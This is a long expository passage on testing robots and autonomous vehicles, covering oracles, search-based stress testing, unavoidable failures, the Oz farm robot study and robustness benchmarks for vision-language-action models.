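An input with a legal value can still be invalid because of its timing. For example, a robot may accept both "extend the arm" and "drive fast", but should not do both at once. Powell and colleagues tested protection against such badly timed commands on Dala, a research rover at LAAS that they configured as a planetary explorer. The system under test was the software layer that controls the rover's hardware and accepts commands from the programs above it.

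The researchers started with a valid script for a typical mission, in which the rover drives to set locations, takes photographs and communicates with an orbiter. A program then randomly deleted, inserted or reordered commands to produce 300 altered scripts. Seven were so clearly faulty that the software rejected them before the test. They ran the other 293 on a simulated rover with each of three versions of the control layer.

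The altered scripts rarely described a sensible mission, so asking whether the rover completed it would have made little sense. The researchers instead judged the logs by 21 safety properties, such as "these two activities never run at the same time" or "this activity starts only after those have succeeded". This is the same change of oracle as in the slush example.

A version that rejected every command would satisfy many of these properties, so the researchers also counted commands that the software blocked without need. They called a run good if the software never hung, never let a forbidden command through and never blocked a permitted one:

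| Version of the control layer | Good runs out of 293 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GenoM, the established version | 217 | 74.1% |
| BIP-A, an early version built with formal methods | 213 | 72.7% |
| BIP-B, a corrected version of BIP-A | 281 | 95.9% |

The tests showed that BIP-A's developers had accidentally left out the part meant to enforce the order in which certain activities could start. As a result, BIP-A blocked none of the commands that broke these ordering rules.

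BIP-B's remaining failures included 11 runs in which it appeared to let forbidden commands through. The researchers examined these by hand and concluded that the oracle's verdicts were wrong. When two events happened almost together, the log could reverse the order in which they occurred inside the software. The researchers warn that the same effect could make a real failure look like a pass, which nobody would have a reason to recheck.

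Running the 293 scripts took around 25 hours, while analysing the logs took about 30 minutes. The researchers could add or correct a property and reanalyse the logs without repeating the tests.

### Searching for harsh situations

Some situations are difficult even when every input is valid and every other road user obeys the rules. Random tests may take a long time to reach them. Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose harder situations, with the goal of finding dangerous ones. Coverage-guided generation is used instead to find situations that have not been tested yet.

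For the delivery robot, the search could work like this:

1. Describe each situation by a few numbers, such as the depth of the slush, the speed of a pedestrian and the moment when the pedestrian turns towards the robot.
2. Simulate a batch of situations and score each by how close the robot came to a collision.
3. Keep the most dangerous ones, combine their numbers or change them slightly, and simulate the results.
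4. Repeat until the robot fails or the computing time runs out.

Li and colleagues point out that combining two dangerous situations is only a heuristic. Deep slush from one and a fast pedestrian from the other may produce a harmless run, perhaps because the pedestrian has already gone by. The search may also settle on moderately dangerous situations and never reach the worst, so passing it does not show that a robot is safe.

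Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. At each step of a simulation, a program controls disturbances such as sensor noise or the movements of pedestrians. It receives a reward if the robot fails and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures with the most probable disturbances it can.

Suppose that in each second a pedestrian walks on with a probability of 90%, slows down with a probability of 9%, or jumps sideways with a probability of 1%. The search finds that the robot hits the pedestrian if the pedestrian either slows down twice or jumps sideways twice. If the penalty is the logarithm of the probability, it is 2 × ln 0.09 ≈ −4.8 for the two slowdowns and 2 × ln 0.01 ≈ −9.2 for the two jumps. If the other steps are equal, the search ranks the slowdowns higher because they are 81 times as likely.

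An engineer would want to fix that failure first. But the ranking is unreliable if the assumed probabilities are wrong, and children may jump sideways far more often than the assumed 1% of the time. The search also finds individual failures without estimating the total probability of failure, so it can miss the combined risk from many rare failures.

### Failures that nobody could have prevented

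Critics of search can object that it mostly finds failures that are unavoidable or too improbable to matter. The evidence that Li and colleagues collected on simulated driving tests gives a lot of support to the part about unavoidable failures:

| Test method | Accidents examined | Not attributable to the car under test |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars with random starting positions and constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
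| AV-Fuzzer, a search program | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz, a search program | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software | 104 | 25 (24%) |

In many of these accidents, a simulated vehicle did something that made the accident unavoidable for the car under test. Li and colleagues use the term "false rejection" for failing a car in a situation it could not have handled. Even valid failures can be repetitive. Another program, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents, but only four were distinct. The others differed only in objects that should not have affected the car.

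The method with the worst result in the table chose its starting positions at random, so the table doesn't show that search is the problem. The common weakness is that nobody checked whether a safe response existed. This can be very hard to check. Li and colleagues argue that making other vehicles react to the car, so that they endanger it but always leave it an escape, is as complex as designing a safe autopilot.

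Their solution is to test short situations in which the car must give way. The other vehicles then only have to follow the traffic rules, and the tester can fix their movements in advance. For a merge, the tester can also calculate the hardest situation that the car could still handle by going first. In that situation, the approaching vehicle drives at the speed limit and another vehicle stands still beyond the merge point.

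Suppose the car under test is 10 metres from the merge point, travels at 5 m/s, and can accelerate at 2 m/s². If it accelerates all the way, it arrives after 1.53 seconds at 8.1 m/s. With a speed limit of 50 km/h, the approaching car covers 21.3 metres in that time. If the car under test keeps its speed instead, it needs 2 seconds, in which the approaching car covers 27.8 metres. Ignoring the lengths of the vehicles, this gives three ranges:

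| Distance of the approaching car | Safe choices | Use of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 21.3 m | Wait | Shows whether the car gives way |
| 21.3 to 27.8 m | Wait, or accelerate and go first | Shows whether the car judges the gap correctly |
| More than 27.8 m | Also carry on at the same speed | Shows little, since a careless car passes too |

To go first, the car also needs room to stop behind the stationary vehicle. Braking at 6 m/s² from 8.1 m/s takes 5.4 metres. In slush, where the car might brake at only 2 m/s², stopping takes about 16 metres. A tester who calculated the limits for a dry road and then ran the tests in slush would fail the car for crashes it could not have avoided by braking.

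This calculation resolves the objection for situations with one conflict and known braking and acceleration. It is much harder to do for a robot among schoolchildren, but a tester can at least review each failure and list the unavoidable ones separately. Tests with unavoidable collisions may still be worth running, because the robot can brake to make the collision less severe and should not drive on afterwards.

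Hutchison and colleagues describe a case in which developers ignored a bug report because they thought the input that caused the failure was implausible. Testers had found that a robot arm could receive an unlimited negative angle and hit the robot's own base. A few weeks later, the developers accidentally triggered the bug on the real robot, and they fixed it after the arm seriously damaged an expensive tool mounted on its end.

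Developers' intuition is a poor guide to which failures are plausible, although one anecdote chosen by the testers doesn't show that most improbable failures will happen. At 5,000 deliveries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per delivery will happen about every 200 days. It is sensible to estimate how often each failure would occur and how much harm it would do before deciding which ones to fix.

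### A boundary from a safety certificate

The boundary for the navigation method in *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, described earlier, follows from the method's mathematics. A simulated robot moves across a grid and may enter a cell only after its scans provide enough evidence that the cell is free. The researchers cap the collision probability at δ = 5% per mission and divide this equally among the map's N cells.

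For each visible cell, a scan gives a noisy reading Z that averages 1 if the cell is occupied and −1 if it is free. The noise has a known standard deviation σ. The robot adds up 2Z/σ² over its scans and certifies the cell as free when the sum falls to −ln(N/δ), which is about −15.5 on a map of 512 by 512 cells. A free cell lowers the sum by 2/σ² per scan on average, so the expected number of scans is roughly 15.5σ²/2. This is about 3 scans for the lowest noise level in the nominal tests (σ = 0.6), 11 for the highest (σ = 1.2), and 17 for the stronger noise in the first stress suite (σ = 1.5).

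The robot gives up after 32 scans in one place. If it has seen a free cell only from there, the sum is still short of the threshold after 32 scans with a probability of about 0.1% at σ = 1.2, but 4% at σ = 1.5. A mission needs many cells, so this probably explains many of the unfinished missions under stronger noise:

| Test suite | Do the certificate's assumptions hold? | New method | Four scans at every position |
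|---|---|---|---|
| 324 nominal scenarios | Yes | All completed | All completed |
| 54 with stronger noise | Yes | 40 completed, 14 unfinished, no collisions | All completed |
| 54 with persistent sensor errors | No | None completed, no collisions | 30 completed, 17 unfinished, 7 collisions |

The stronger noise is outside the nominal range but within the assumptions, since the readings are still independent and the robot knows the noise level. The 5% limit on collisions therefore still applies, and only the expectation of finishing every mission is open to dispute. The new method did not collide in these 54 scenarios, but 54 clean runs alone can only support a limit of about 5.5%. The simpler method did better here because it finished every mission and used fewer scans on average (137 versus 162).

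A persistent error is different because more scans don't remove it. If the sensor shifts every reading of one cell in the same direction, the robot may collect a lot of evidence for the wrong conclusion. The limit on collisions therefore no longer applies.

The researchers were right to report the three suites separately, because a pooled success rate mostly reflects how many stressful runs the tester included. Pooling the suites would have given the new method 364 completed missions out of 432, or 84%. Running both stress suites twice would have lowered this to about 75% without any change to the robot.

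### Grades and small steps for disputed conditions

Whether slush falls inside the boundary may remain in dispute, but the tester still has to judge the runs. A graded oracle helps because it records more than pass or fail. Li and colleagues distinguish three ways driving software can respond to a conflict when a safe response exists: it can act unsafely, act safely but more cautiously than necessary, or act safely and make good progress. For the delivery robot, these correspond to a collision, a safe stop and a delivery.

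The tester can combine these grades with gradually harder conditions. Suppose the robot makes 20 runs at each depth of slush, with these hypothetical results:

| Depth of slush | Delivered | Stopped safely | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 cm | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 cm | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 cm | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 cm | 3 | 17 | 0 |

The company could use the second column to choose the maximum slush depth at which it promises delivery, perhaps 3 cm. The safe stops at 4 and 5 cm would then count as passes. The collisions at 2 cm are failures whatever the limit, and they are also the strangest result, because the robot had none in deeper slush. It may detect deep slush and slow down, but misclassify shallow slush as wet pavement.

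A tester could easily miss those collisions by running only the hardest condition and assuming that a robot that passes it will be safe in easier ones. The odd result in the BARN competition is a reason to doubt that assumption. Li and colleagues call software rational if passing a harder test implies passing the easier ones. They tested eight openly available autopilots in simulated merges, lane changes and two types of junction, and found that five were not rational.

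Four of the five systems used end-to-end machine learning. Each sometimes passed a test but had an accident or broke a safety rule in an easier version of it. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the affected types of situation. The fifth system, Apollo, did this in 3.9% of lane-change cases. It also waited needlessly in 12.7% of merging cases, which a test that counted only collisions would have recorded as passes.

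All eight autopilots also misjudged gaps near the point where it becomes safe to go first. An autopilot called Transfuser did worst, making this error in 71.5% of its cases at junctions with give-way signs. Li and colleagues concentrated on close decisions, so these figures are not accident rates for ordinary driving.

They also checked whether an autopilot that passes a test from the start would pass if the test began halfway through. Seven of the eight autopilots behaved inconsistently when braking, and all eight did when accelerating. Apollo needed 26 metres more to brake when it began at 27.5 m/s than when it had begun at 30 m/s and already slowed to 27.5 m/s. CARLA's autopilot crossed one junction safely, but when they restarted the test from a position and speed it had passed through on the way, it accelerated less and hit the approaching car.

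This is a problem for coverage as well as step-by-step testing. If the same position and speed can lead to different behaviour, a tester who marks that situation as covered has tested only one way of arriving in it. The uniformity hypothesis then fails even when the surroundings are described perfectly.

Li and colleagues conclude that a driving test is informative only if a safe response exists, the car must react to stay safe, and the oracle checks traffic rules and progress as well as collisions. They give less weight to common proxies for difficulty, such as the number of nearby vehicles, because dense traffic can also reduce risk by slowing everyone down. They recommend designing autopilots to behave consistently, although they find it hard to imagine how to guarantee this for systems that learn the whole driving task.

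Their experiments cover only simple conflicts in simulation, and commercial autopilots may do better. But until a developer has evidence of consistent behaviour, testers should not skip the easy steps. For the delivery robot, this means testing it at every depth of slush, including the shallow ones, and starting some runs on dry pavement and others in the slush.

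## What did testing a farm robot under nominal and random conditions show?

The slush runs are invented, but researchers at LAAS have tested a real farm robot, Oz, in simulation, in one ordinary field and in 80 randomly generated ones. Naïo Technologies, a small company in Toulouse, makes Oz to weed vegetable fields. Sotiropoulos describes both sets of tests in the same thesis as the Mana difficulty experiments. *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2019) and *The virtual lands of Oz*, a 2020 paper on the same study, compare the simulated results with the company's own outdoor tests.

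Oz weighs 110 kg without its tools and drives between rows of vegetables at 0.4 metres per second. A laser scanner at the front follows the rows, while two cameras look for the red stakes that mark both ends of each row. After the last plant, Oz makes a U-turn and enters the next space to be weeded. The farmer enters the mission beforehand and leaves the robot to work alone. The system under test was the navigation software, part of a code base of about 151,000 lines.

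### Fields generated from a line of text

Naïo had no document describing the fields Oz must handle. The researchers had to reconstruct D, the set of conditions the specification covers, from about thirty simulation files the developers had written for their own use.

The researchers first drew a class model, a diagram of the kinds of object in a world and how they fit together. A world has a terrain, a mission and a field. The field has rows and weeds, and each row has plants and two stakes. The first version had 31 parameters, which the researchers cut to 15 after talking to Naïo. According to *The virtual lands of Oz*, that version also allowed for missing or misplaced stakes, but Naïo thought this too stressful for the robot. This decision ruled out a plausible condition before testing began, since a farmer could easily knock over a stake with a tractor.

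These are the main features that still varied:

| Part of the world | Feature | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Bumpiness | 0 (flat) to 1 |
| Field | Number of rows | 1 to 3 |
| Field | Space between neighbouring rows | 0.65 to 1.65 m |
| Field | Weed density | 0 to 5 |
| Row | Crop | Leeks or cabbages |
| Row | Length | 5 to 15 m |
| Row | Chance that a plant is missing | Up to 5% |
| Mission | Starting side, weeding along the outer edges, two passes in wide spaces | Yes or no for each |

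A grammar then defined which lines of text describe a valid world. Each line has three parts, separated by hyphens, for the terrain, the mission and the field. The tester can fix a value or write "r" to have the program choose it, so "0.00-r-r" produces flat ground with a random mission and a random field. The grammar also rejects impossible combinations. For example, a field with three rows must have exactly two spaces between them.

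Once the program has chosen the parameters, it fills in the details at random. For example, it might choose a bumpiness of 0.4 and then generate one of the many surfaces with that bumpiness. Each full set of parameters is like one of the boxes in a coverage criterion, because it stands for many fields in which Oz may behave differently. In the random campaign, the program chose all the parameters.

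### An oracle that lets the robot give up

Naïo had no list of requirements that a program could check either. The researchers drew up eight properties with the company's help, based on the kinds of failure they had seen in an earlier study of Mana's bugs:

| Property | Role in the verdict |
|---|---|
| P1. A U-turn takes 5 to 7 manoeuvres | A violation fails the run |
| P2. Oz keeps a set distance from the row | Recorded only |
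| P3. Oz weeds the spaces in the right order | A violation fails the run |
| P4. Oz stays below its speed limit | Switched off |
| P5. Oz hits no plant or stake | A violation fails the run |
| P6. Oz stays inside the field boundary | A violation fails the run |
| P7. Oz knows its own position accurately enough | Recorded only |
| P8. Oz stops within 50 cm of reporting an error | A violation fails the run |

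They switched off P4 because the simulator left out engine braking, so the virtual robot sometimes rolled downhill faster than the real one could.

The listed properties do not require Oz to finish weeding the field. Oz may abandon a mission at any time if it reports an error and stops, so a run can pass even if the robot weeds only one row. In the terms used for the delivery robot, P5, P6 and P8 belong to the weaker requirement R, and P1 and P3 are only parts of the full requirement S.

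The collision check was also lenient. It counted a collision only if the robot covered the centre of a plant's base, so Oz could brush against the outer leaves of a cabbage without a collision being recorded. Oz also counted as leaving the field only when its centre crossed the boundary.

### Seven failures and 192 failures

For the nominal campaign, the researchers chose a field that Naïo already used in its simulations, with three rows on flat, slightly grassy ground. They ran the same mission, which included two U-turns, 400 times. For the random campaign, they ran the robot five times in each of 80 generated worlds, which took about 24 hours.

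| | Nominal campaign | Random campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Different worlds | 1 | 80 |
| Runs | 400 | 400 |
| Passed | 393 | 208 |
| Failed | 7 (1.75%) | 192 (48%) |

Sotiropoulos found the second result surprising because Naïo considered the software mature. Its engineers usually simulated a single mission before taking the robot outdoors. At a failure rate of 1.75%, a single run of the nominal field passes about 98% of the time, so the engineers would have needed about 170 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

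In the random campaign, Oz hit something in 142 runs, weeded the spaces in the wrong order in 70, left the field in 57 and stopped too late after an error in 14. These counts add up to more than 192 because some runs violated several properties. No run violated the limit on manoeuvres per U-turn.

The main contrast between the campaigns is between one field and many. The nominal campaign contained only one field, and Waeselynck and colleagues state that the random parameters were meant to represent reasonable operating conditions, so the results don't show that Oz coped with normal conditions and failed in abnormal ones. Among the 80 random worlds, 32 produced no failure in five runs. If Naïo had picked one of the 80 at random as its standard test, it would have had a 40% chance of choosing a world in which the software looked sound. A few more nominal fields would have made the comparison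 much more informative.

### The same field with different verdicts

Oz doesn't drive exactly the same path each time, even when the world and the mission are identical. The verdict changed between runs in 23 of the 80 worlds:

| Failures in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | 32 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 25 |

Oz failed at least once in 48 worlds. With only one run in each, the researchers would have seen a failure in about 38 of them on average. Collisions were also hard to repeat, since only 13 of the 40 worlds with a collision had one in all five runs.

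Whether testers need to repeat each mission, as Sotiropoulos concludes, depends on what they want to learn. Five runs in one world tend to end alike, so they give less information about fields in general than five runs in different worlds. As a result, the overall failure rate of 48% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which 400 different worlds with one run each would have reduced to about 5. But the repeats identified 25 worlds in which Oz failed every time, and a developer looking for the cause would much rather start with those.

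### What the failing runs had in common

Most failures involved the U-turn. Of the 213 collisions, 64% happened just after a U-turn, as Oz entered the next space, and another 13% happened during the turn. In the runs where Oz took the spaces in the wrong order, its most common error was to go back through the space it had just weeded.

Sotiropoulos also calculated how strongly each parameter correlated with the verdict. Oz failed more often when there were more rows, the spaces between them were wider, the crop was cabbage, or the field lay to the robot's left. The number of rows matters because more rows require more U-turns. Wider spaces may matter for the same reason, since Oz can weed a space wider than 0.9 metres in two passes, with an extra turn in between.

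The evidence on bumpy ground is contradictory. When comparing the two campaigns, Sotiropoulos writes that bumps seem to have a large influence on failures, but later reports correlations that show no apparent effect of either bumps or weeds, and calls this counterintuitive and in need of further study. This kind of correlation can miss a nonlinear effect, and a campaign that varies everything at once isn't well suited to isolating the effect of one feature. The researchers could have settled the question by running the same 80 worlds again on flat ground.

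### Could a farmer have such a field?

Naïo tested the same software outdoors during this period and later reviewed examples of the simulated failures with the researchers. The comparison separated real problems from failures caused only by the simulation, though some failures remained unexplained. Three of the real problems show that what a failure means depends on how the field is judged.

In one simulated run, Oz starts along the outside of a row of leeks, makes its U-turn badly, and hits a stake and three leeks. Any vegetable farmer could have this field, so the run is a conformity failure. Naïo's engineers had seen the same behaviour outdoors and considered it critical. They could not trace it to one specific fault and rewrote the whole U-turn function. The failures with the field on the left also count as conformity failures, because farmers can hardly avoid that layout. Naïo has since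 corrected the defect.

In the second case, Oz went outside the field while turning. The field boundary lies 1.5 metres beyond the stakes and the outer rows. In some runs Oz turned and lined up correctly, but its centre crossed this boundary by a centimetre or two, so part of its body was tens of centimetres outside. Nobody had reported this from the field tests. Naïo confirmed the problem but did not shorten the turn, because tighter manoeuvres would have made turning even more difficult. Instead, it revised the conditions of use to provide more space.

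Under the old conditions, such a run is a conformity failure. If a farmer now has only 1.5 metres of free ground, the same run falls outside D, and Oz has to meet only R, for instance by not driving onto a road. The change also leaves the farmer less land to plant. Sotiropoulos notes that a wider margin means shorter rows in the same plot. An extra half metre at each end would take up 1% of a 100-metre plot, but 10% of a 10-metre plot.

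The third case happens in the middle of a row. On rough ground the laser scanner pitches with the robot, and Oz briefly stops detecting the plants. The software then estimates the direction from the robot's recent movement, and a wrong estimate sends the robot into the crop. *The virtual lands of Oz* reports that the generated terrain was rougher than real fields tend to be, so these collisions are best treated as robustness findings.

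However, the same guess had failed outdoors, in a row where many consecutive plants had not grown. Such rows are common on farms, so this was a conformity failure. The simulation had not reproduced this version of the failure because its gaps were only two or three plants long. If Naïo had dismissed the simulated collisions because the ground was unrealistic, it would have ignored evidence of a fault that also affects ordinary fields. Naïo now advises farmers to fill large gaps with stakes or similar objects, which narrows D again, and is studying better ways to guess the direction.

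### The same software outdoors

Naïo held five half-day field sessions. Loading, travel and setup left only one or two hours of each session for testing. The operators judged the robot by eye and recorded 23 navigation failures. The LAAS researchers learned about these failures only after analysing their own results, which makes the agreement between their results and the operators' records more convincing.

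| Problem | Field tests | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty U-turn | 65% of failures | 75% of failing runs |
| Too little space for the U-turn | Not noticed | Found |
| Wrong guess after losing the row | Found | Found |
| Slow alignment at the start of a row | Found | Found after a change to the oracle |
| One stake detected as two | Found | Missed |
| Wrong position after skidding | Found | Missed |
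| End of row not detected | Not in these sessions, but in rare cases later | Two runs, cause unknown |
| Late stop after an error | Never seen | Caused by the simulator |
| Speeding downhill | Never seen | Caused by the simulator |

Waeselynck and colleagues calculate that problems also found in simulation caused 20 of the 23 field failures (87%). This is a strong result for such a crude simulator, but it seems to include the slow alignment, which the original oracle did not detect. The researchers noticed it only after the field results prompted them to replace P2 with a new check for large distances from the row. The 87% therefore measures what the simulator could reproduce, and the original oracle would have caught somewhat less.

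The slow alignment can leave the first two or three metres of a row unweeded. Naïo considers this minor because real rows are typically more than 100 metres long. In a simulated 10-metre row, the unweeded stretch would be up to 30% of the work.

The simulation missed both problems because it was too simple. Effects in real camera images can make one stake look like two, but the simulated stakes stood out perfectly against a plain background. Skidding depends on how the wheels grip the soil, and the researchers had replaced Naïo's detailed wheel model with plain cylinders and no ground friction because the accurate version needed too much computing power. Image disturbances could be added to the simulation, but realistic soil would take more computing power.

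Sotiropoulos reported the late stops in 2018 as a failure previously unknown to Naïo, and the thesis's first recommendation was to correct the stopping logic. Later analysis traced the late stops to a bug in the simulation scripts, not the robot's software, so an engineer who followed the recommendation would have searched the wrong code. At most 14 of the 192 failing runs depended on the stopping property, but the researchers and Naïo did not have time to review all the others together, and some may have other causes that nobody has identified.

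The 48% failure rate is not a good estimate for farms. At 0.4 metres per second, Oz drives along a 10-metre row in 25 seconds and a 100-metre row in just over four minutes. It therefore spends far more of its time turning in simulation than in a real field, and it performed worst at turning. The simulation was good at revealing kinds of failure, including several that the field sessions had not shown, such as going back to a row weeded earlier. Naïo would need runs with realistic row lengths and soil to estimate how often a customer's robot will fail.

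Waeselynck and colleagues report that the study led Naïo to switch to a lighter simulator that is easier to maintain, and to test on a set of diverse cases instead of one standard field.

### Old bugs from Mana

An earlier study had given the researchers reason to expect useful results from simple physics. They had gone through about ten years of changes to Mana's navigation code, picked out those that corrected a fault, and asked whether a simulation could have triggered each fault and what an oracle would have needed to detect it. As mentioned at the beginning, 32 of the 33 faults were reproducible. The exception was a conflict between turning on the spot and building a map. Turning made the real robot vibrate, which spoiled the map, and the simulator did not include vibration.

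About a third of the faults were ordinary programming errors, such as memory leaks and wrong array indices. Sotiropoulos recommends looking for these with standard tools before testing navigation. Other faults appeared even in tests on flat, empty ground with a straight path to the goal, which are conformity tests under any definition.

Some faults needed a more particular situation:

- Three faults in the reporting of blocked paths needed a dead end narrow enough to make Mana stop instead of circling.
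- One of these three also needed the dead end to surround the goal, so that Mana reported an error on arrival when it should have reported success.
- Another fault needed a deep hole, which the sensors could not see into. The software could then choose a path through ground it had not observed.
- Some faults depended on settings, such as how far ahead the software searched for a path. The developers had not archived the settings with the code, so the researchers had to work out the right values.

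The Mana difficulty experiments could not have exposed the fault with the surrounded goal, because the researchers had kept the area around each goal clear to avoid impossible missions. Nobody had put dead ends into the world model, but random obstacles created them in various widths.

The 32 out of 33 result is weaker evidence than the Oz comparison. The researchers put some of the old faults back into the current software and triggered them, but for others they relied on reading the code and asking an engineer who had worked on it to confirm their conclusions. The sample also contains only faults already found and fixed, mostly through informal outdoor tests of a few situations, so it probably has too many easy ones. With Oz, the faults were unknown when the researchers designed the tests, and simulation missed two of the problems that turned up outdoors. One of these came from camera images,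 which Mana's laser-based navigation didn't use. For a robot that relies on cameras, the realism of the images may matter more than Mana's bug history suggests.

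## What is normal for a robot that learned from data?

Engineers wrote the navigation code of Mana and Oz by hand. Many newer robots use a controller that learned from recorded examples, often demonstrations in which a person steered the robot. For these robots, testers have a second possible way to separate normal from abnormal conditions, which is to use the distribution of the training data (the kinds of situation it contains and how often each occurs). *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) takes this approach. It counts an input as in-domain for a neural network if it resembles the training data, and notes that accuracy usually falls significantly outside that range.

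### Two boundaries that need not match

A manufacturer describes its operating domain D in words and limits, such as "up to 5 cm of fresh snow", while training data consist of sensor readings. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the two as different concepts. If the delivery company fits a new camera, D can stay the same even though every new image differs from the training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, so a mismatch between D and the training data is unsurprising.

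A situation can lie inside or outside each boundary, which gives four combinations:

| Delivery robot's situation | In the domain? | In the training data? | Test it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet pavement at noon, recorded on thousands of trips | Yes | Yes | Conformity test by S, sampled as often as in service |
| 4 cm of fresh snow, when the company recorded only in summer | Yes | No | Conformity test by S, with many extra runs in snow |
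| Fifteen people around the robot, a common sight in the recordings, when the domain allows ten | No | Yes | Robustness test by R: does the robot stop although the scene is familiar? |
| A flooded underpass that nobody recorded | No | No | Robustness test by R: does the robot notice and stop? |

The declared domain determines which requirement applies in every row. The training data help the tester decide where to look for failures and help the developer decide how to fix them, for instance by recording trips in snow.

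The summer-trained robot in the snow is probably the most dangerous case, because the company has promised deliveries in snow and nobody has a reason to keep the robot indoors. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), which sorts the inputs of aircraft systems in a similar way, warns that monitoring in operation may fail to detect such novelties inside the domain. A detector of unfamiliar scenes would not flag the crowd, so the robot has to count the people instead.

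The training distribution is also a poor guide to where a robot will succeed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes situations with too little training data, such as a traffic sign that appears in only a few images, from gaps in what the model has learned, such as a sign it misses because of the training settings.

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, found both kinds of mismatch on a physical arm. They trained π0, a general-purpose robot model, on demonstrations at two table heights, 1 and 3 inches above a reference level, and tested it in 2,331 trials. It did much worse at 1 inch than at 3, although both heights had the same number of demonstrations. Setting the table at 2 inches, a height missing from the demonstrations, lowered performance less than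 the other changes did. Moving an object about 15 cm into a part of the table without demonstrations lowered it most, slightly more than moving the camera by about 76 cm. The researchers point out that this ranking depends on how far each thing is moved.

### Small changes to simulated tasks

π0 is a vision-language-action model. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs the next short series of arm movements. Researchers usually compare such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects in very slightly different starting positions. A high score therefore mainly demonstrates success inside the training distribution.

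Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates of two of them. Its last column is a judgement about what a household user would expect, not a finding of the benchmark:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Ordinary for a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| Scene camera moved or turned | 59.7% | 15.8% | A tilt of 2° is, a shift of 75° around the scene is not |
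| Arm starts in another pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | Yes, if the shift is small |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 61.0% | Yes |
| Different lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | Mostly |
| Different table or background | 92.4% | 78.5% | Yes |
| Blur and other image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | Only if mild |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | Yes |

OpenVLA-OFT's fairly good result with reworded instructions is misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. Its success fell almost to zero when the instruction named a different object in the same scene, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. A tester who tried only paraphrases would have recorded many passes for a model that made little use of its instructions.

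The oracle has to change with the wording of the instruction. *Colosseum V2* (2026) treats paraphrases, instructions for another task, random English words and no instruction as separate cases. A paraphrase leaves requirement S unchanged. With random words, the robot should arguably do nothing, so completing the original task would be a failure. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the arm still fetched the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the empty place where the bottle usually stood.

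Moving the objects caused the most complete failures. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded on one group of tasks after the objects were moved, and the newer π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs. All three had scored above 90% on the standard tasks. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for two versions of another model on five tasks in which two objects swapped places.

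Changes can also do more harm together than their separate effects would predict. If a model keeps 80% of its success under either of two changes, it would keep 64% under both if the effects were independent. Fei and colleagues consistently found that OpenVLA-OFT kept less than independence would predict. In Liao and colleagues' tests on a physical arm, the losses from separate changes roughly added up, which would leave 60% in this example, also below 64%.

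### Results from 2026

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen. In 2025, the best of the ten models scored 69.6% across all the altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a newer model, compared with 98.2% on the unaltered tasks, and attributes much of the remaining weakness to changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements. But in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models averaged 58% under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot.

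Lighting now seems to be a smaller problem, at least in simulation. The models in *RoboLab* (2026) succeeded in 90–100% of runs across different shadows, colour temperatures and a 500-fold range of brightness, but they often needed the camera on the arm's wrist to stay close to its usual position.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, kept every task fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up, in five steps from everyday drift to a markedly different set-up. At the mildest step, somebody might have twisted the camera by 2° or the gripper pads might have worn down by 5%. At the strongest, the camera was off by 25°. For the eight models tested on all tasks, average success was:

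| Unaltered | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 76.7% | 59.1% | 50.9% |

The models handled changes that an owner might not notice. Extra training on altered images helped one model handle camera changes, but not faults that leave the images unchanged, such as a miscalibrated arm.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, is harsher. It tested seven models under 22 changes at three strengths, and their success fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Covering part of the camera's view reduced success most, to about a third of its normal level on average. Adding an irrelevant object reduced it least, to 78% of normal. A user would expect the robot to cope with the extra object, and probably with some partly hidden views, but not with dropped motor commands, which were also among the changes.

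These two benchmarks give conflicting results on errors in the arm's reported position. Cui and colleagues found that noise in this position caused no loss, and OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97% of runs on one group of tasks when the reported position was completely corrupted. In Chen and colleagues' tests, noise in the reported hand position reduced the models' success to 39% of its normal level, and OpenVLA-OFT kept 7% of its normal success at the strongest setting for missing position data. The difference may come from the amount of noise or from the software that connects each model to the simulator, which Chen and colleagues test together with the model. A developer should repeat the test on the actual robot before relying on either result.

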